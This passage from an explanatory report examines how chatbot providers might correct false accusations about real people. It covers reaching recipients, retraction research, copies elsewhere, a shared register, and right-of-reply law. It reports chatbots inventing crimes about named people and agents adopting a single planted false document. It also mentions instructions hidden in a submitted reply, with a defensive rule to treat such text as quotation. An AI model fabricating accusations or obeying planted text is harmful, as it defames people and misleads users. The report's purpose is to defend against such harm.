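| Martin Bernklau | Why did his name appear with these crimes? | He covered the trials as a court reporter |
| Brian Hood | What was his role in the bribery affair? | He discovered the bribery and reported it |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Where did such a detailed story come from? | ChatGPT made it up; there was no such crime or trial |

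Holmen's case is the hardest, because there is no real culprit for readers to blame instead. The correction can say that the murders never happened and that no source reported them. It shouldn't confirm which details about his family ChatGPT got right. Doing so would help explain why the story seemed convincing, but it would also give strangers private information about his children.

The provider must also know that an explanation is true before using it. Blaming a namesake for something the model invented would be convenient, but it would be a second false statement. Even a true explanation can harm the namesake, who may have served his sentence years ago. Naming Jeffrey Leon Battle helps readers check a widely reported terrorism case, but for a minor or old conviction, "another man with a similar name" would usually be enough.

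A provider can test its wording before using it widely. It could show readers a false summary about an invented lecturer, give half of them the bare correction and half the full one, and ask them a few days later to rate how likely they would be to invite him to speak. It would need about 400 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in their ratings. That is more than most of the experiments on John or the warehouse had, but few for a company with millions of users.

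## Reaching the people and pages that already have the falsehood

A correction helps only if it reaches the people who saw the false statement. In the invented example from earlier, a chatbot accuses a television presenter of tax fraud in 1,500 answers a month. Even with a well-worded correction, the provider must find the people who received those answers, and it has no record of some of them.

### Whom a provider can reach

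The easiest people to reach are account holders whose chats the provider still stores. The provider can place the correction directly beneath the false answer and notify them. The placement also matters because when a user continues an old chat, the model processes the earlier messages again, including its own false statement, and may build on it. Some chatbots also save facts from past chats as a "memory" for later ones. The provider should correct this memory too, because a false accusation an employer once received about a job applicant could resurface weeks later in a chat about whom to interview.

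| Who saw the statement | How the provider could reach them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder, chat still stored | Correction beneath the answer, plus a notice | Finding the chat |
| Account holder who deleted the chat | No way, once the provider has erased its copy | No record of what they saw |
| Logged-out user | A notice if the same browser returns | No address |
| Reader of a public post or shared chat | Correction at the same web address | Most readers never come back |
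| User of a business customer's chatbot | Through the business customer | The provider doesn't know who they are |
| User of a downloaded model | No way | The chat never leaves the user's machine |

In 2025, OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so many would be gone before a provider had ruled on a complaint. The provider could search chats earlier, when it imposes a temporary block. But it shouldn't delay a deletion a user requested just to send that user a correction.

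Business customers leave a large gap in whom a provider can reach. An insurer that builds a chatbot on a provider's model deals with its own users. The provider receives their questions but usually not their names, and its contract may forbid it to keep the text. The provider can still tell the insurer which claim was false, when the model was making it and what the right facts are. The contract could require the insurer to pass this on to its users.

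### Searching stored chats

The provider could search its stored chats for the false answers, using the claim filter described earlier. Engineers would limit the search to the dates when the faulty model version was running and the products that used it, and staff would review a sample of the filter's decisions. Neither the filter nor the staff would need access to the rest of the chat.

Even so, the search intrudes on people's privacy. Users tell chatbots about illnesses and divorces, and the search produces a list of everyone who asked about a particular person. A politician would want that list, and so would a violent man whose former wife has been asking about his convictions. The complainant should therefore learn only how many people received the false answer, and the provider should delete the list once it has sent the notices. Because people will want to use the search for other purposes,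 the provider should also log every search and allow searches only for claims it has already found to be false.

Even a small error rate in the filter can spread the accusation to people who hadn't seen it. In the example, users ask 50,000 questions a month about the presenter, and 48,500 of the answers don't mention fraud. Suppose each answer went to a different person, 60% of these people have accounts, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers. The provider would send 900 notices to account holders who saw the accusation and 291, about a quarter of the total, to account holders who didn't. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would reduce the 291 to 29, so staff should check borderline matches before any notices go out.

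The notice can itself spread the accusation, for instance if someone else sees it on the user's locked phone. A message such as "We have corrected an answer you received on 3 March" avoids this. It is too vague to serve as the correction, but it only has to bring the user back to the chat, where the full correction appears.

Sometimes there will be nobody else to notify. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered his sons when he asked it about himself. If a search found that no one else had received the story, the provider could at least tell him so. If other people did receive an accusation against a private person, the provider should ask the accused before contacting the recipients, since some people would rather let strangers forget.

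### How many people see a notice

Of the 1,500 people who received the accusation against the presenter, 900 have accounts. If 40% of them open the notice, it reaches 360 people, or 24% of everyone who saw the accusation:

$$1{,}500 \times 0.60 \times 0.40 = 360$$

If the search missed a tenth of the stored answers, the number would fall to 324. Better wording could persuade more account holders to open the notice, but 600 people would still never receive it.

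That is still far better than publishing a correction and hoping that people find it. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, combined a survey of 2,525 Americans with records of the web pages they visited in the last weeks of the campaign. About a quarter of Americans visited a fact-checking site in that time. But of the 111 people in the sample who read an article that fact-checkers had debunked, only three (2.7%) also read the fact-check. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Many of these readers liked the false claims about the other side. Someone who asked a chatbot about a television presenter has less reason to avoid the truth, but no reason to look for a correction.

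The social network X sends corrections to some of the people who have already seen a false post. Its users write Community Notes, which appear beneath misleading posts once enough raters find them helpful. After a note has been visible for 24 hours, X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to the post, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). Social Media Today dates these notifications to 2023. In July 2026 Musk announced that X would send a direct message instead, which is harder to overlook. People who only read the post, usually the great majority, get nothing. A chatbot provider is better placed to reach readers because it has a record of each answer it sent to an account.

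The main weakness of Community Notes is that they are slow. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that notes waited a median of about six hours for a verdict, whether a person or an AI had written them. Engadget quotes a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, which found that notes reduce further spread but often arrive after the most viral stage. A chatbot's answers don't go viral the way posts do, so delay does less harm, although an employer may have made a decision before a notice arrives.

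Notes also lead some people to withdraw what they wrote. Across 264,600 posts, authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if only other note-writers could see it, according to the University of Rochester. Deleting a post stops it from spreading but also removes the place where a returning reader would have found the correction. If a chatbot such as Grok makes a false accusation in a public post, the provider should replace the text with a correction at the same address, as Ars Technica did with its story. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that one AI that writes Community Notes publicly corrected itself, acknowledging its error and attaching a screenshot of the incorrect note. A screenshot would be a bad idea for an accusation against a person, because anyone could repost it without the correction.

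### What retracted papers show about notices

Scientific journals have long withdrawn false claims, and researchers have counted how often other scientists go on citing them. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* examined 792 retracted papers with citations and found 6,327 citations made after retraction. Of the 792 papers, other scientists cited 621 (78%) at least once after retraction and 238 (30%) more often after retraction than before.

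These totals, which make retraction look useless, depend on how long each paper was available before and after it was retracted. *Continued use of retracted papers* cites a study that compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 papers and found that citations fell for 240 of them. But papers lose citations with age anyway. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study in which citations of suspect clinical trials rose and fell in much the same way whether or not the trials had received a retraction or warning. Journals had taken an average of five years to publish the notices, so most of the damage had probably happened already.

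Even a famous retraction takes years to become common knowledge. The Lancet partially retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking vaccination to autism in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that only 38% of the works citing it between 2005 and 2010 mentioned the partial retraction. By 2018, 54 of 61 citing works (89%) mentioned a retraction.

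The best evidence on direct notices comes from an experiment with RetractoBot, a program that emails scientists when a journal retracts a paper they have cited. Without it, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science explains, they would learn of the retraction only if they happened to see the notice. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided about 16,000 retracted papers into two groups and sent 246,749 emails to people who had cited papers in one group. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in new citations.

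But the emails did tell people something new, since 80.6% of the 15,667 answers to a survey question in the email came from people who had been unaware of all the retractions it listed. Only about one email in 16 drew an answer, though, and people who were surprised may have been more likely to reply. The citations counted in the study also included some by scientists who had never cited the paper before and so never got an email. A notice to past readers can't prevent new ones from picking up the same claim, so notifying the 900 account holders is no substitute for stopping the chatbot from repeating the accusation.

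### Retraction inside the conversation

Correction would be simpler if the model noticed and withdrew its own error while the user was still reading. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often this happens. They asked three small open models for things like a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", although it would correctly answer "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model had the knowledge to reject, and let the model continue writing. It withdrew between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

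Whether a model withdraws an answer seems to depend on its internal state when it finishes that answer. Yang and Jia trained a simple detector to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal numbers. On the models' own errors, the detector was poor at spotting falsehoods but good at predicting which answers the model would withdraw. When they pushed the internal numbers towards "false", the models withdrew more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones. Pushing the numbers towards "true" nearly stopped the withdrawals.

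Yang and Jia got better results by training one of the models on examples. It then withdrew 85% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 90% on another. However, 22% of the answers it withdrew on the first set were correct. Withdrawing a true statement about a birthplace is harmless, but withdrawing one about a surgeon's suspension could mislead a patient.

Yang and Jia left out models that reason at length before answering, which often reverse themselves along the way. Such models may catch more errors before the user sees them. But checking against its own knowledge can't help a model that has no relevant knowledge, which is usually the case when it invents a crime. A model with no information about Holmen could only guess again if asked separately whether he ever stood trial.

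In those cases, the provider learns of the error from a complaint, perhaps months after the chat ended. Whether it then has a duty to go back to the user is partly a moral question, which *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) treats formally. In the paper's example, a legal assistant relies on an old rule and tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then later learns that it is 15. The paper proves that a duty to state only what one believes never requires the assistant to correct this, because the statement was honest when made and doesn't become a lie later. It therefore adds a duty of "persistent honesty", which forbids a speaker to let someone go on believing what the speaker no longer believes.

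Consequentialism also requires the correction, as long as the client can still meet the deadline. Once the deadline has passed, it permits silence, but persistent honesty still requires the assistant to tell the client.

A false accusation harms someone outside the conversation, and it can go on doing so after the reader has acted on it, so a late correction can still help. An employer who rejected an applicant last month may repeat the reason to a colleague or see the same name on another application. In Icard and colleagues' example, by contrast, the wrong answer harms only the client who received it, and only once. A provider could still use the second result as an excuse not to correct an accusation, because corrections of chatbot answers will often come after the reader has acted. Silence has better consequences mainly when a notice would do more harm than the old answer, for example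 by reviving a minor accusation that the reader has forgotten.

### Copies on other websites

Some users publish what a chatbot tells them, and the provider can't edit their pages. A recent German judgment concerns the same problem for newspapers. In January 2022 Bild reported that the singer Helene Fischer had given birth at home, although her child was born in a clinic. Bild published corrections that May, but copies of its article remained online, and other media had written their own stories that cited Bild.

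Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided on 31 March 2026 (case VI ZR 157/24) that Bild must try to have the false statement removed from the copies. Copying is a typical risk of publishing online, so the original publisher is responsible for it. The publisher has to tell whoever runs a page with a copy that the statement is false and ask them to delete it. It doesn't have to guarantee the result, as heise online's *Digital Cleaning Crew* points out. The published corrections weren't enough because they didn't ensure that the people hosting the copies would learn of the error.

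| | Court of appeal in Berlin | BGH |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on another website | Bild must act | Bild must act |
| Copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages | No duty, because search engines don't find them | Bild must act, because a targeted search still does |
| Other media's own stories citing Bild | Bild must act | No duty, because each outlet decides what to publish |

The duty applies only if the statement is demonstrably false and the effort is reasonable in view of the harm. It covers only pages that were online at the last hearing on the facts, and Fischer had to find the copies and give their addresses. She has to pursue each of the other media outlets over its own stories. She also has to pay 83% of the costs of the appeals, because she had asked for much more than she got.

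The distinction between a copy and a separate story would be useful in chatbot cases. The provider could write to the owner of a web page that repeats a false answer word for word, while a blogger who draws on the answer to write a new article is responsible for that article. But a provider could object that it sent the answer to one person, who then chose to publish it. That objection is weaker where the product has a button for sharing chats, and it may fail where the provider sells answers to businesses for use on their own sites. The BGH left open whether a news agency, whose reports are meant for others to reprint, has wider duties than a newspaper, and a provider with business customers looks rather like a news agency.

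In a case like Reuben Binns's, where nobody knows which model wrote the page, no provider would have to accept responsibility. A provider that receives a complaint can still test whether its model produces the quotation and exclude the page from its search results.

Asking people to correct their pages often achieves little. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues emailed authors up to three times about 86 medical reviews and guidelines that relied on retracted trials. Removing the trials would probably have changed the findings of about half of these publications. The researchers got replies about 44, and a year later only nine carried a correction. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62% but didn't lead to more corrections. Avenell and colleagues recommend marking such publications until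 the authors have dealt with the problem. A provider could similarly attach a warning to the page in its own search system while it waits for the owner to correct it.

Website owners may respond better, because deleting one sentence is easier than redoing a medical review. Some copies of the falsehood will survive anyway. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that about 82% of the official versions of retracted papers carried a clear retraction label, but notes that copies in university archives and elsewhere may not.

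A single surviving copy of a falsehood can mislead an AI system. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which search many documents before writing a report, by adding one plausible false document to the records. The agents often adopted its conclusion, even on tasks they had previously solved, although the right answer was still in the records. A forgotten page that calls Brian Hood a convict could therefore spread the falsehood through AI systems even if few people read the page itself.

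### Copies in other models

Other companies' models may have learned the same falsehood from the same pages, and a published correction doesn't reliably change what they write. Retracted papers are the best test of this, because journals publish formal notices that anyone can look up.

Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, asked ChatGPT to judge the quality of 217 retracted or seriously questioned papers, 30 times each. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or serious concerns. When the researchers asked whether claims from such papers were true, ChatGPT answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

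To check whether models know about retractions but don't mention them unless asked, Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models without web access directly whether 161 retracted papers had been retracted. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models still described between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted, often replying that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction.

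The models seldom made the opposite mistake, but in 55 answers they wrongly reported that a sound paper had been retracted, sometimes inventing a detailed notice. One such notice accused a paper's real authors of plagiarism and named a journal that had supposedly withdrawn it. A provider therefore shouldn't let a model write from memory about whether a statement has been corrected. The wording should come from the complaint decision.

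Web search helps only partly. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. The tools have changed since, but many could already look things up. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions about a paper correctly for eight of the 15. Three tools made for researchers didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview of a topic, the tools included between 13% and 53% of the retracted papers without a warning. A public list of retractions helps only if a system checks for them when it retrieves a paper.

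### What a shared register would need

Someone falsely accused by several chatbots currently has to complain to each provider. A shared register would let one decision reach all of them. The Retraction Watch database already does something like this for science, and DeVito and colleagues note that citation software increasingly uses such sources to warn researchers. But a false statement about a person has no fixed title or identification number, as a scientific paper usually does, so an entry would have to define both the person and the claim.

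| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The person | Jeffery Battle, aerospace lecturer and Air Force veteran |
| The false claim | He received an eighteen-year prison sentence |
| The right facts | The sentence belongs to Jeffrey Leon Battle, a different man |
| Evidence | The court record |
| Cause | Conflation, found in search summaries |
| Decision | Who decided, when, and when to review it |

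How much other providers should do would depend on the cause of the falsehood. A conflation or a false web page can affect any system that uses the same sources, so every provider should test for it. An invented crime, however, may appear in only one model's output, and reporting it to a dozen companies would spread the accusation for little benefit. The body that runs the register could first run a quick test to see whether other models make the same claim.

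Chatbots would also have to use the register when they answer. A chatbot's system could look up the person's entry, as it would a verified record, and correct the answer before the user sees it. Merely adding the entries to training data would probably fail, as it apparently has for most retracted papers, and could teach a model to associate the person with the crime.

The register should not be public because, like a provider's verified records, it would list damaging accusations against real people. Replacing the names with scrambled codes would not protect them much, since anyone could scramble a list of likely names and compare the results. It would be safer to let only approved providers search the register, one person at a time, with a limit on requests and a record of who made them. Each entry should contain only the personal information needed to tell the person apart from others.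 heise online's *Commercial Register* reports a separate BGH decision that company directors can have unnecessary private data deleted from Germany's official business register, even if the same data circulates elsewhere. People should likewise be able to have their entry deleted, for instance once no current model repeats the claim.

A mistake in the register would be worse than a mistake by one provider, because it could remove a true report from every major chatbot at once. A politician who has failed to persuade one company might try the register instead. The body that runs the register should be independent of complainants and providers, and newspapers should be able to appeal entries that contradict their reports. Providers should also see the evidence and be free to reject an entry if they give written reasons. That would make the system slower and less uniform, but people could notice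 a wrong decision more easily if some chatbots still gave the disputed report and its source.

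## Giving the person a right of reply

A right of reply requires the publisher to carry an answer written by the accused person, even if the publisher disagrees with it. In a correction, the provider decides what was false and chooses the words.

In some countries the person can reply without proving that the original statement was false. In Germany, someone who wants a newspaper to retract a claim must prove that it is untrue, but doesn't need that proof to have a reply published, according to *Abwehrmöglichkeiten bei Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzungen durch die Medien* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service. The newspaper can't alter the reply, but it may add a note distancing itself from the contents.

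Replies are fast because no one has to decide whether the disputed statement is true. Under Section 20 of the *MStV*, the German states' joint treaty on media, a person who is refused a reply by an online news site can go to court under the procedure for interim orders. They don't have to show that the matter is urgent, and no full trial follows. In a Munich case about a printed newspaper, a tennis player applied on 15 November 2023 and had an order by 1 December, though he lost on appeal. By contrast, Arve Hjalmar Holmen's data protection complaint was still pending after 20 months.

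French law allows a reply even to a true statement. In *Question écrite n° 19708* (2013), Zimmermann, a member of parliament, asked about a town whose newsletter had printed a court ruling in the town's favour without comment. The interior ministry answered that the resident named in the ruling could demand that the newsletter print a reply. The right exists so that people can explain themselves, whether or not the writer did anything wrong. A newspaper that refuses a valid request risks a fine of €3,750.

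### Who may reply, and how

The international texts leave much more to national law than the detailed German and French laws do. Article 28 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive covers television. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2004)16* (2004) is non-binding advice from a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 14 of the American Convention on Human Rights applies mainly in Latin America, since the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

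| | Germany, online | France, online | EU directive | Council of Europe | American Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may reply | Any person or body the claim affects | Anyone the text names or identifies | Any person or company whose legitimate interests the claim damaged | Any person or company whose rights the claim affects | Anyone the statement injured |
| To what | Factual claims | Any mention | False facts on television | Inaccurate facts | Inaccurate or offensive statements or ideas |
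| Time to ask | Without delay, within 6 weeks of the text coming down and 3 months of it going up | 3 months from when the text went up | Long enough to use the right | A "reasonably short time" | National law decides |
| Length | Not unreasonably longer than the claim | No longer than the text, and at most 200 lines | National law decides | What the correction needs | National law decides |
| Placing | Same presentation, directly linked to the claim | Below the text or linked from it | A time and manner that suit the broadcast | Same prominence as far as possible | Same outlet |
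| Grounds for refusal | No legitimate interest, too long, not factual, criminal content, late or unsigned | Unrelated to the text, or people can answer on the site themselves | Unjustified, unlawful or indecent | Similar, plus harm to others or a different language | National law decides |

The rules on where a reply appears are strict because it should reach the people who saw the accusation. French newspapers must print it in the same place and type as the article, and French broadcasters must give it an equivalent audience, according to a ministerial answer to the Assemblée nationale. In print, even someone mentioned in a short item can have fifty lines, as the justice minister told the Assemblée nationale. Online, the reply can be no longer than the text that provoked it, so if a chatbot's whole answer were "Yes, for fraud", the person could reply with only three words.

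*Décret no 2007-1527 du 24 octobre 2007 relatif au droit de réponse* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2007) sets out the French procedure for websites. The person must send the request in a way that guarantees their identity, such as a registered letter, and must specify the disputed passages. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports a case in which a judge rejected a claim because neither the request nor the reply had identified those passages. If the publisher refuses the request, the person has only three months to sue, under a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023).

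The decree also lets the person state in the request that they will withdraw it if the publisher deletes or corrects the passage within three days. Many people would prefer that, since a reply leaves the false accusation in place.

French law doesn't give a right of reply on services where people can answer for themselves. Coulomme, Abomangoli and colleagues (2023), in *Amendement n° 733*, argued that this exception makes the online right largely useless because it excludes the main social networks. The National Assembly rejected their proposal to remove it. Coulomme and colleagues had a point, since a comment under a post may be far less visible than the post, and the rules on where a reply must appear are meant to prevent that.

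### A reply that failed

The tennis player's case shows how little room for error German law allows. The Süddeutsche Zeitung had published a full-page article about him and his former partner. Its introduction stated that prosecutors had issued a penalty order against him for domestic violence, an accusation he denied. A penalty order settles a minor criminal case without a trial unless the accused objects, as he did. German prosecutors can only apply for such an order, and a court issues it, so he demanded a reply stating that the prosecutors had not issued one.

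The introduction was wrong, and a lower court ordered the newspaper to print the reply. In January 2024 Munich's higher regional court reversed the decision (*OLG München's Fehlendes berechtigtes Interesse für Gegendarstellungsanspruch (2024)*). The article explained a few sentences later that a court had issued the order it was reporting on, and the judges assumed that the newspaper's average reader would read that far. If a passage is ambiguous, a German court deciding on a reply adopts the meaning that is best for the publisher.

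The judges also found the reply misleading. Simply denying that the prosecutors had issued the order would suggest they had nothing to do with it, when they had asked for it. A slightly longer sentence would have avoided the problem. The judges mentioned the argument that the words "and the influencer P." made the reply too wordy, but they didn't need to decide it. The player had to pay the costs.

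They would have treated the front page of a tabloid differently, because many people at a newsstand read only the headline. An AI summary above search results is more like that headline than an introduction on page three. Many users read the summary without opening any of the pages below, so a link to accurate text does little to excuse a false summary.

### The American objection

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government cannot force newspapers to print replies. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, was running for the Florida House of Representatives in 1972 when the Miami Herald printed editorials against him. A 1913 Florida law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply for free, in an equally conspicuous place and the same kind of type. The Herald refused to print Tornillo's replies,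 and he sued.

The Court struck down the law unanimously. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that ordering a newspaper to print something restricts its freedom just as forbidding it to print something does. A reply costs money and takes up space. Editors might avoid having to print replies by writing less about candidates, which would reduce the public debate the law was meant to widen. Burger added that the law would be invalid even if replies cost nothing, because deciding what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job.

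Tornillo's side had argued that most cities no longer had competing newspapers, so people attacked by a newspaper had nowhere else to answer. Burger described this argument at length and took the problem seriously, but did not accept a legal duty to publish as the solution.

Five years earlier, the Court had reached the opposite result for broadcasting. A radio station in Pennsylvania had aired an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook, and federal rules entitled Cook to free airtime for a reply. The Court upheld those rules in *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted to broadcast, so the government could require licence holders to let others speak. The *Tornillo* judgment doesn't mention *Red Lion*. The rule on personal attacks ended in 2000.

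Justice William Brennan noted in *Tornillo* that the decision left open whether a state may let people who prove a defamatory falsehood demand a retraction. An American law that made providers publish corrections after such proof might therefore be constitutional, even though a law that made them publish replies would not be. In Germany, a reply is easier to get than a correction.

### Whether these rules cover a chatbot

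None of the five clearly covers a chatbot's answer as written.

Germany's *MStV* gives a right of reply only against online services with journalistic and editorial content. Universität Greifswald's media law lecture notes, *§ 6* (2026), explain this as content a service produces under its own editorial responsibility. A newspaper's own chatbot might qualify, but ChatGPT probably doesn't, because nobody edits its answers. A paper from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin describes a separate legal category, "intermediaries", for services that mainly aggregate other people's content. An AI search summary partly fits that category, but being an intermediary doesn't create a duty to carry replies.

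French law comes closest to giving people a right of reply to AI statements about them. It gives this right to anyone named in an online service that communicates with the public, which includes sending data at an individual's request unless the data is private correspondence. An AI summary that appears for anyone who searches a name fits this definition fairly well. A chatbot provider could argue that its answers are private correspondence, but an automated answer that a company would give to any stranger is not much like a letter. The law makes an exception for services where people can answer directly. This shouldn't apply to a chatbot, because an accused person who types a denial into their own chat reaches nobody else. It could apply to a false post by Grok on X, where the person can reply underneath.

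Even so, the French decree is written for text that stays in one place. The reply must stay available for as long as the text does, and for at least a day. A French court would have to decide how this rule applies to an answer that one user read once and that the model may generate again later in different words.

The international texts are harder to apply. The EU directive covers only television, and the EU's guidelines on replies in online media, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2004)341* (2006), are not binding. The Council of Europe's recommendation covers media that periodically distribute edited information to the public, and a chatbot's answers are neither periodic nor edited. Article 14 of the American Convention applies only to statements made to "the public in general" through a legally regulated medium. A search summary might qualify in a country that regulates search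 engines, but a private chat probably would not.

In December 2025, a Council of Europe committee adopted the *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The note warns that people can use generative AI to spread false information about journalists, human rights defenders and politicians, but it doesn't mention a right of reply. Its section on remedies is mainly for people whose own freedom of expression an AI system has restricted. It suggests, for example, that they should be able to download their data, get an explanation of how the system works and switch to another product, and that regulators should be able to suspend a product until its provider has fixed it.

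The note comes closest to addressing a case like Brian Hood's in its discussion of impersonation, which raises the question of how people can learn that someone has impersonated them and have the impersonation removed. But ChatGPT didn't impersonate Hood. The note may omit cases like his partly because it deals only with freedom of expression and leaves privacy aside.

The note identifies the main difficulty for a right of reply, which is that generative AI gives each user different content and so creates an "audience of one". The Munich court described a reply as a chance to speak to the same public that the newspaper addressed, but a chatbot has no such public. A reply included in future answers reaches future users, so earlier users still need the kind of notice described in the previous section.

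### A reply inside a model's answer

A provider could still offer a reply voluntarily. This would be most useful when an accusation is disputed and the provider has good reason to keep reporting it, as with the surgeon from the earlier example, whom three former patients accuse of operating without their consent. Nobody has ruled on the accusation, so the provider can't honestly publish a correction, and blocking the accusation would suppress a legitimate news report.

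A reply is a bad remedy for something the model invented. Holmen needs the model to stop generating the claim that he murdered his children, not to add his denial to it. Providers should therefore follow the French decree's order of preference and offer a reply only if they won't remove or correct the statement.

The surgeon would submit an example of the answer, identify the disputed sentence and write a reply of up to about 60 words. Staff would check the surgeon's identity and the form of the reply within three working days. They would not investigate who is right, because that could take months.

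The provider would then store the reply with the surgeon's name, enough detail to rule out other people with the same name, a one-sentence summary of the disputed claim, and the date. This works much like the verified record described earlier, but the two must stay separate because a reply gives only one side's account and the model must always attribute it.

When a user asks about the surgeon, the model first drafts its answer. A claim filter checks whether the draft mentions the disputed accusation, and if it does, the display software adds the reply directly beneath, word for word. The model shouldn't paraphrase it, because a summary could distort it. An answer might look like this:

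> A national newspaper reported in March that three former patients accuse Dr A. of operating on them without their consent. No court or medical board has ruled on the accusation. Dr A. replied on 14 March: "I obtained written consent before all three operations. I have sent the forms to the medical board." We have confirmed that Dr A. wrote this reply but have not checked whether it is true.

The reply appears in the same type as the accusation, and users can read it without clicking. It gives a fact that the board can check, which is more informative than "I deny everything", and it doesn't name the patients. If the user then asks whether the patients consented, the model should answer that Dr A. states they did and that nobody has ruled on it.

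The Council of Europe's recommendation lets a medium refuse a reply that isn't in the language of the original statement, but a chatbot may make the same accusation in fifty languages. So the provider should translate the reply, label the translation as automatic and let the user see the original reply. It should also send the reply to business customers who use the model in their own products, since their software may not show it otherwise.

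The provider should keep the reply for as long as the model reports the accusation, and review it when something changes. If the medical board clears Dr A., the answer should state the board's finding, and Dr A. may no longer need a reply. If the board upholds the accusation, the provider should report that and ask Dr A. for a new reply, because the old one would be misleading.

The provider can test this the same way it tests for recurrence. In an invented example, a tester asks 200 questions about Dr A., and 50 of the answers mention the accusation. The reply appears under 46 of those 50, but also under 3 of the 150 answers that don't mention the accusation. If 1,000 people ask about Dr A. each month and get answers in the same proportions, 20 see the accusation without the reply. Another 15 learn of the accusation only because the reply appeared by mistake, which Dr A. might consider worse.

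### Impostors and self-promotion

In 2004, when the Council of Europe extended its advice on replies to online media, Brickley, a web developer, asked how a website could tell whether a reply came from the person criticised or from a spammer. The danger is greater with a chatbot. Someone posing as Dr A. could submit a "reply" that admits everything, and the provider would attach a false confession to Dr A.'s name.

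German law requires a signature from the person or their legal representative, and the French decree requires proof of identity. A provider should require similar proof. It should also send the reply to a contact address it has found itself, such as the hospital's, and wait for confirmation from there before showing it. This may take an extra day, but an impostor would then need more than an e-mail account to get a reply shown.

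Self-promotion is easier to control. Dr A. might want to add that patients have voted the clinic the best in the region. The provider can refuse that sentence because the reply has to be about the disputed claim, just as a French newspaper can refuse a reply that has nothing to do with the article. But the provider should not cut the sentence for Dr A., because the reply would then no longer be in Dr A.'s own words. Staff should mark what doesn't qualify, return the text and let Dr A. send a new version the same day. The German form is too strict to copy. The tennis player lost over a sentence that a slight rewording could have fixed, and most people who complain to a chatbot company won't have a lawyer to find the right wording.

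### Replies that are false

If replies are published without checking whether they are true, some will be lies. German courts accept this within limits. According to OLG München, a court can refuse a reply as untrue only if the reply bears the "stamp of a lie", contains something the court knows to be false, or is clearly misleading on undisputed facts.

The provider can apply much the same test. Suppose the member of parliament from the earlier example, whom a tribunal fined over expense claims, replies, "No tribunal has ever fined me." The provider should refuse this reply because the tribunal's decision proves it false. The provider should accept "I repaid the money before the hearing" if the decision doesn't contradict it, and the user can weigh it against the report of the fine. The provider should refuse "The tribunal dropped the charge" if the tribunal dropped one charge and fined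 the member for four others.

A reply can also harm someone else. If Dr A. wrote that the three patients were blackmailers, the provider would be spreading a new accusation with no better evidence than the old one. The Council of Europe's recommendation allows a medium to refuse such a reply.

Some false replies will be published, and some users will ignore the notice that nobody has checked them. The Munich court acknowledged that readers usually can't tell who is right, so a printed reply can make them doubt an accurate report. A provider can reduce the damage by keeping the link to the newspaper report in the answer and adding a sourced fact where it has one. The *MStV* doesn't let a website attach its own response directly to a reply, which protects the person from having the publisher's rebuttal right beside their reply. In a chatbot, the fact is better placed in the answer above the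 reply, where the user reads it first.

Someone could also hide instructions to the model in a reply. If the display software adds the reply after the model has finished its answer, the model won't process it until the user asks a follow-up question. Staff should therefore reject anything that looks like an instruction, and the system should pass the text to the model only as a quotation.

### Telling new people about the accusation

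A reply has to refer to the accusation and can therefore spread it, so the reply should appear only when the answer already contains the accusation.

The stored replies should not be published as web pages or used as training data, because other chatbots could misread them as Bing misread Jonathan Turley's denial. The person should also be able to withdraw a reply at any time. Dr A. may decide after a year that few people still ask about the accusation and that the denial now attracts more attention than the newspaper report.

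### Whether a provider should have to carry replies

A voluntary scheme raises no First Amendment problem, because the amendment restricts the government. An American law that made providers carry replies would have to overcome *Tornillo*. Burger's fear that editors would avoid controversy plausibly applies to chatbots too. The easiest way for a provider to avoid replies from politicians is to stop its model from discussing those politicians, and OpenAI's name filters showed that this is simple to do.

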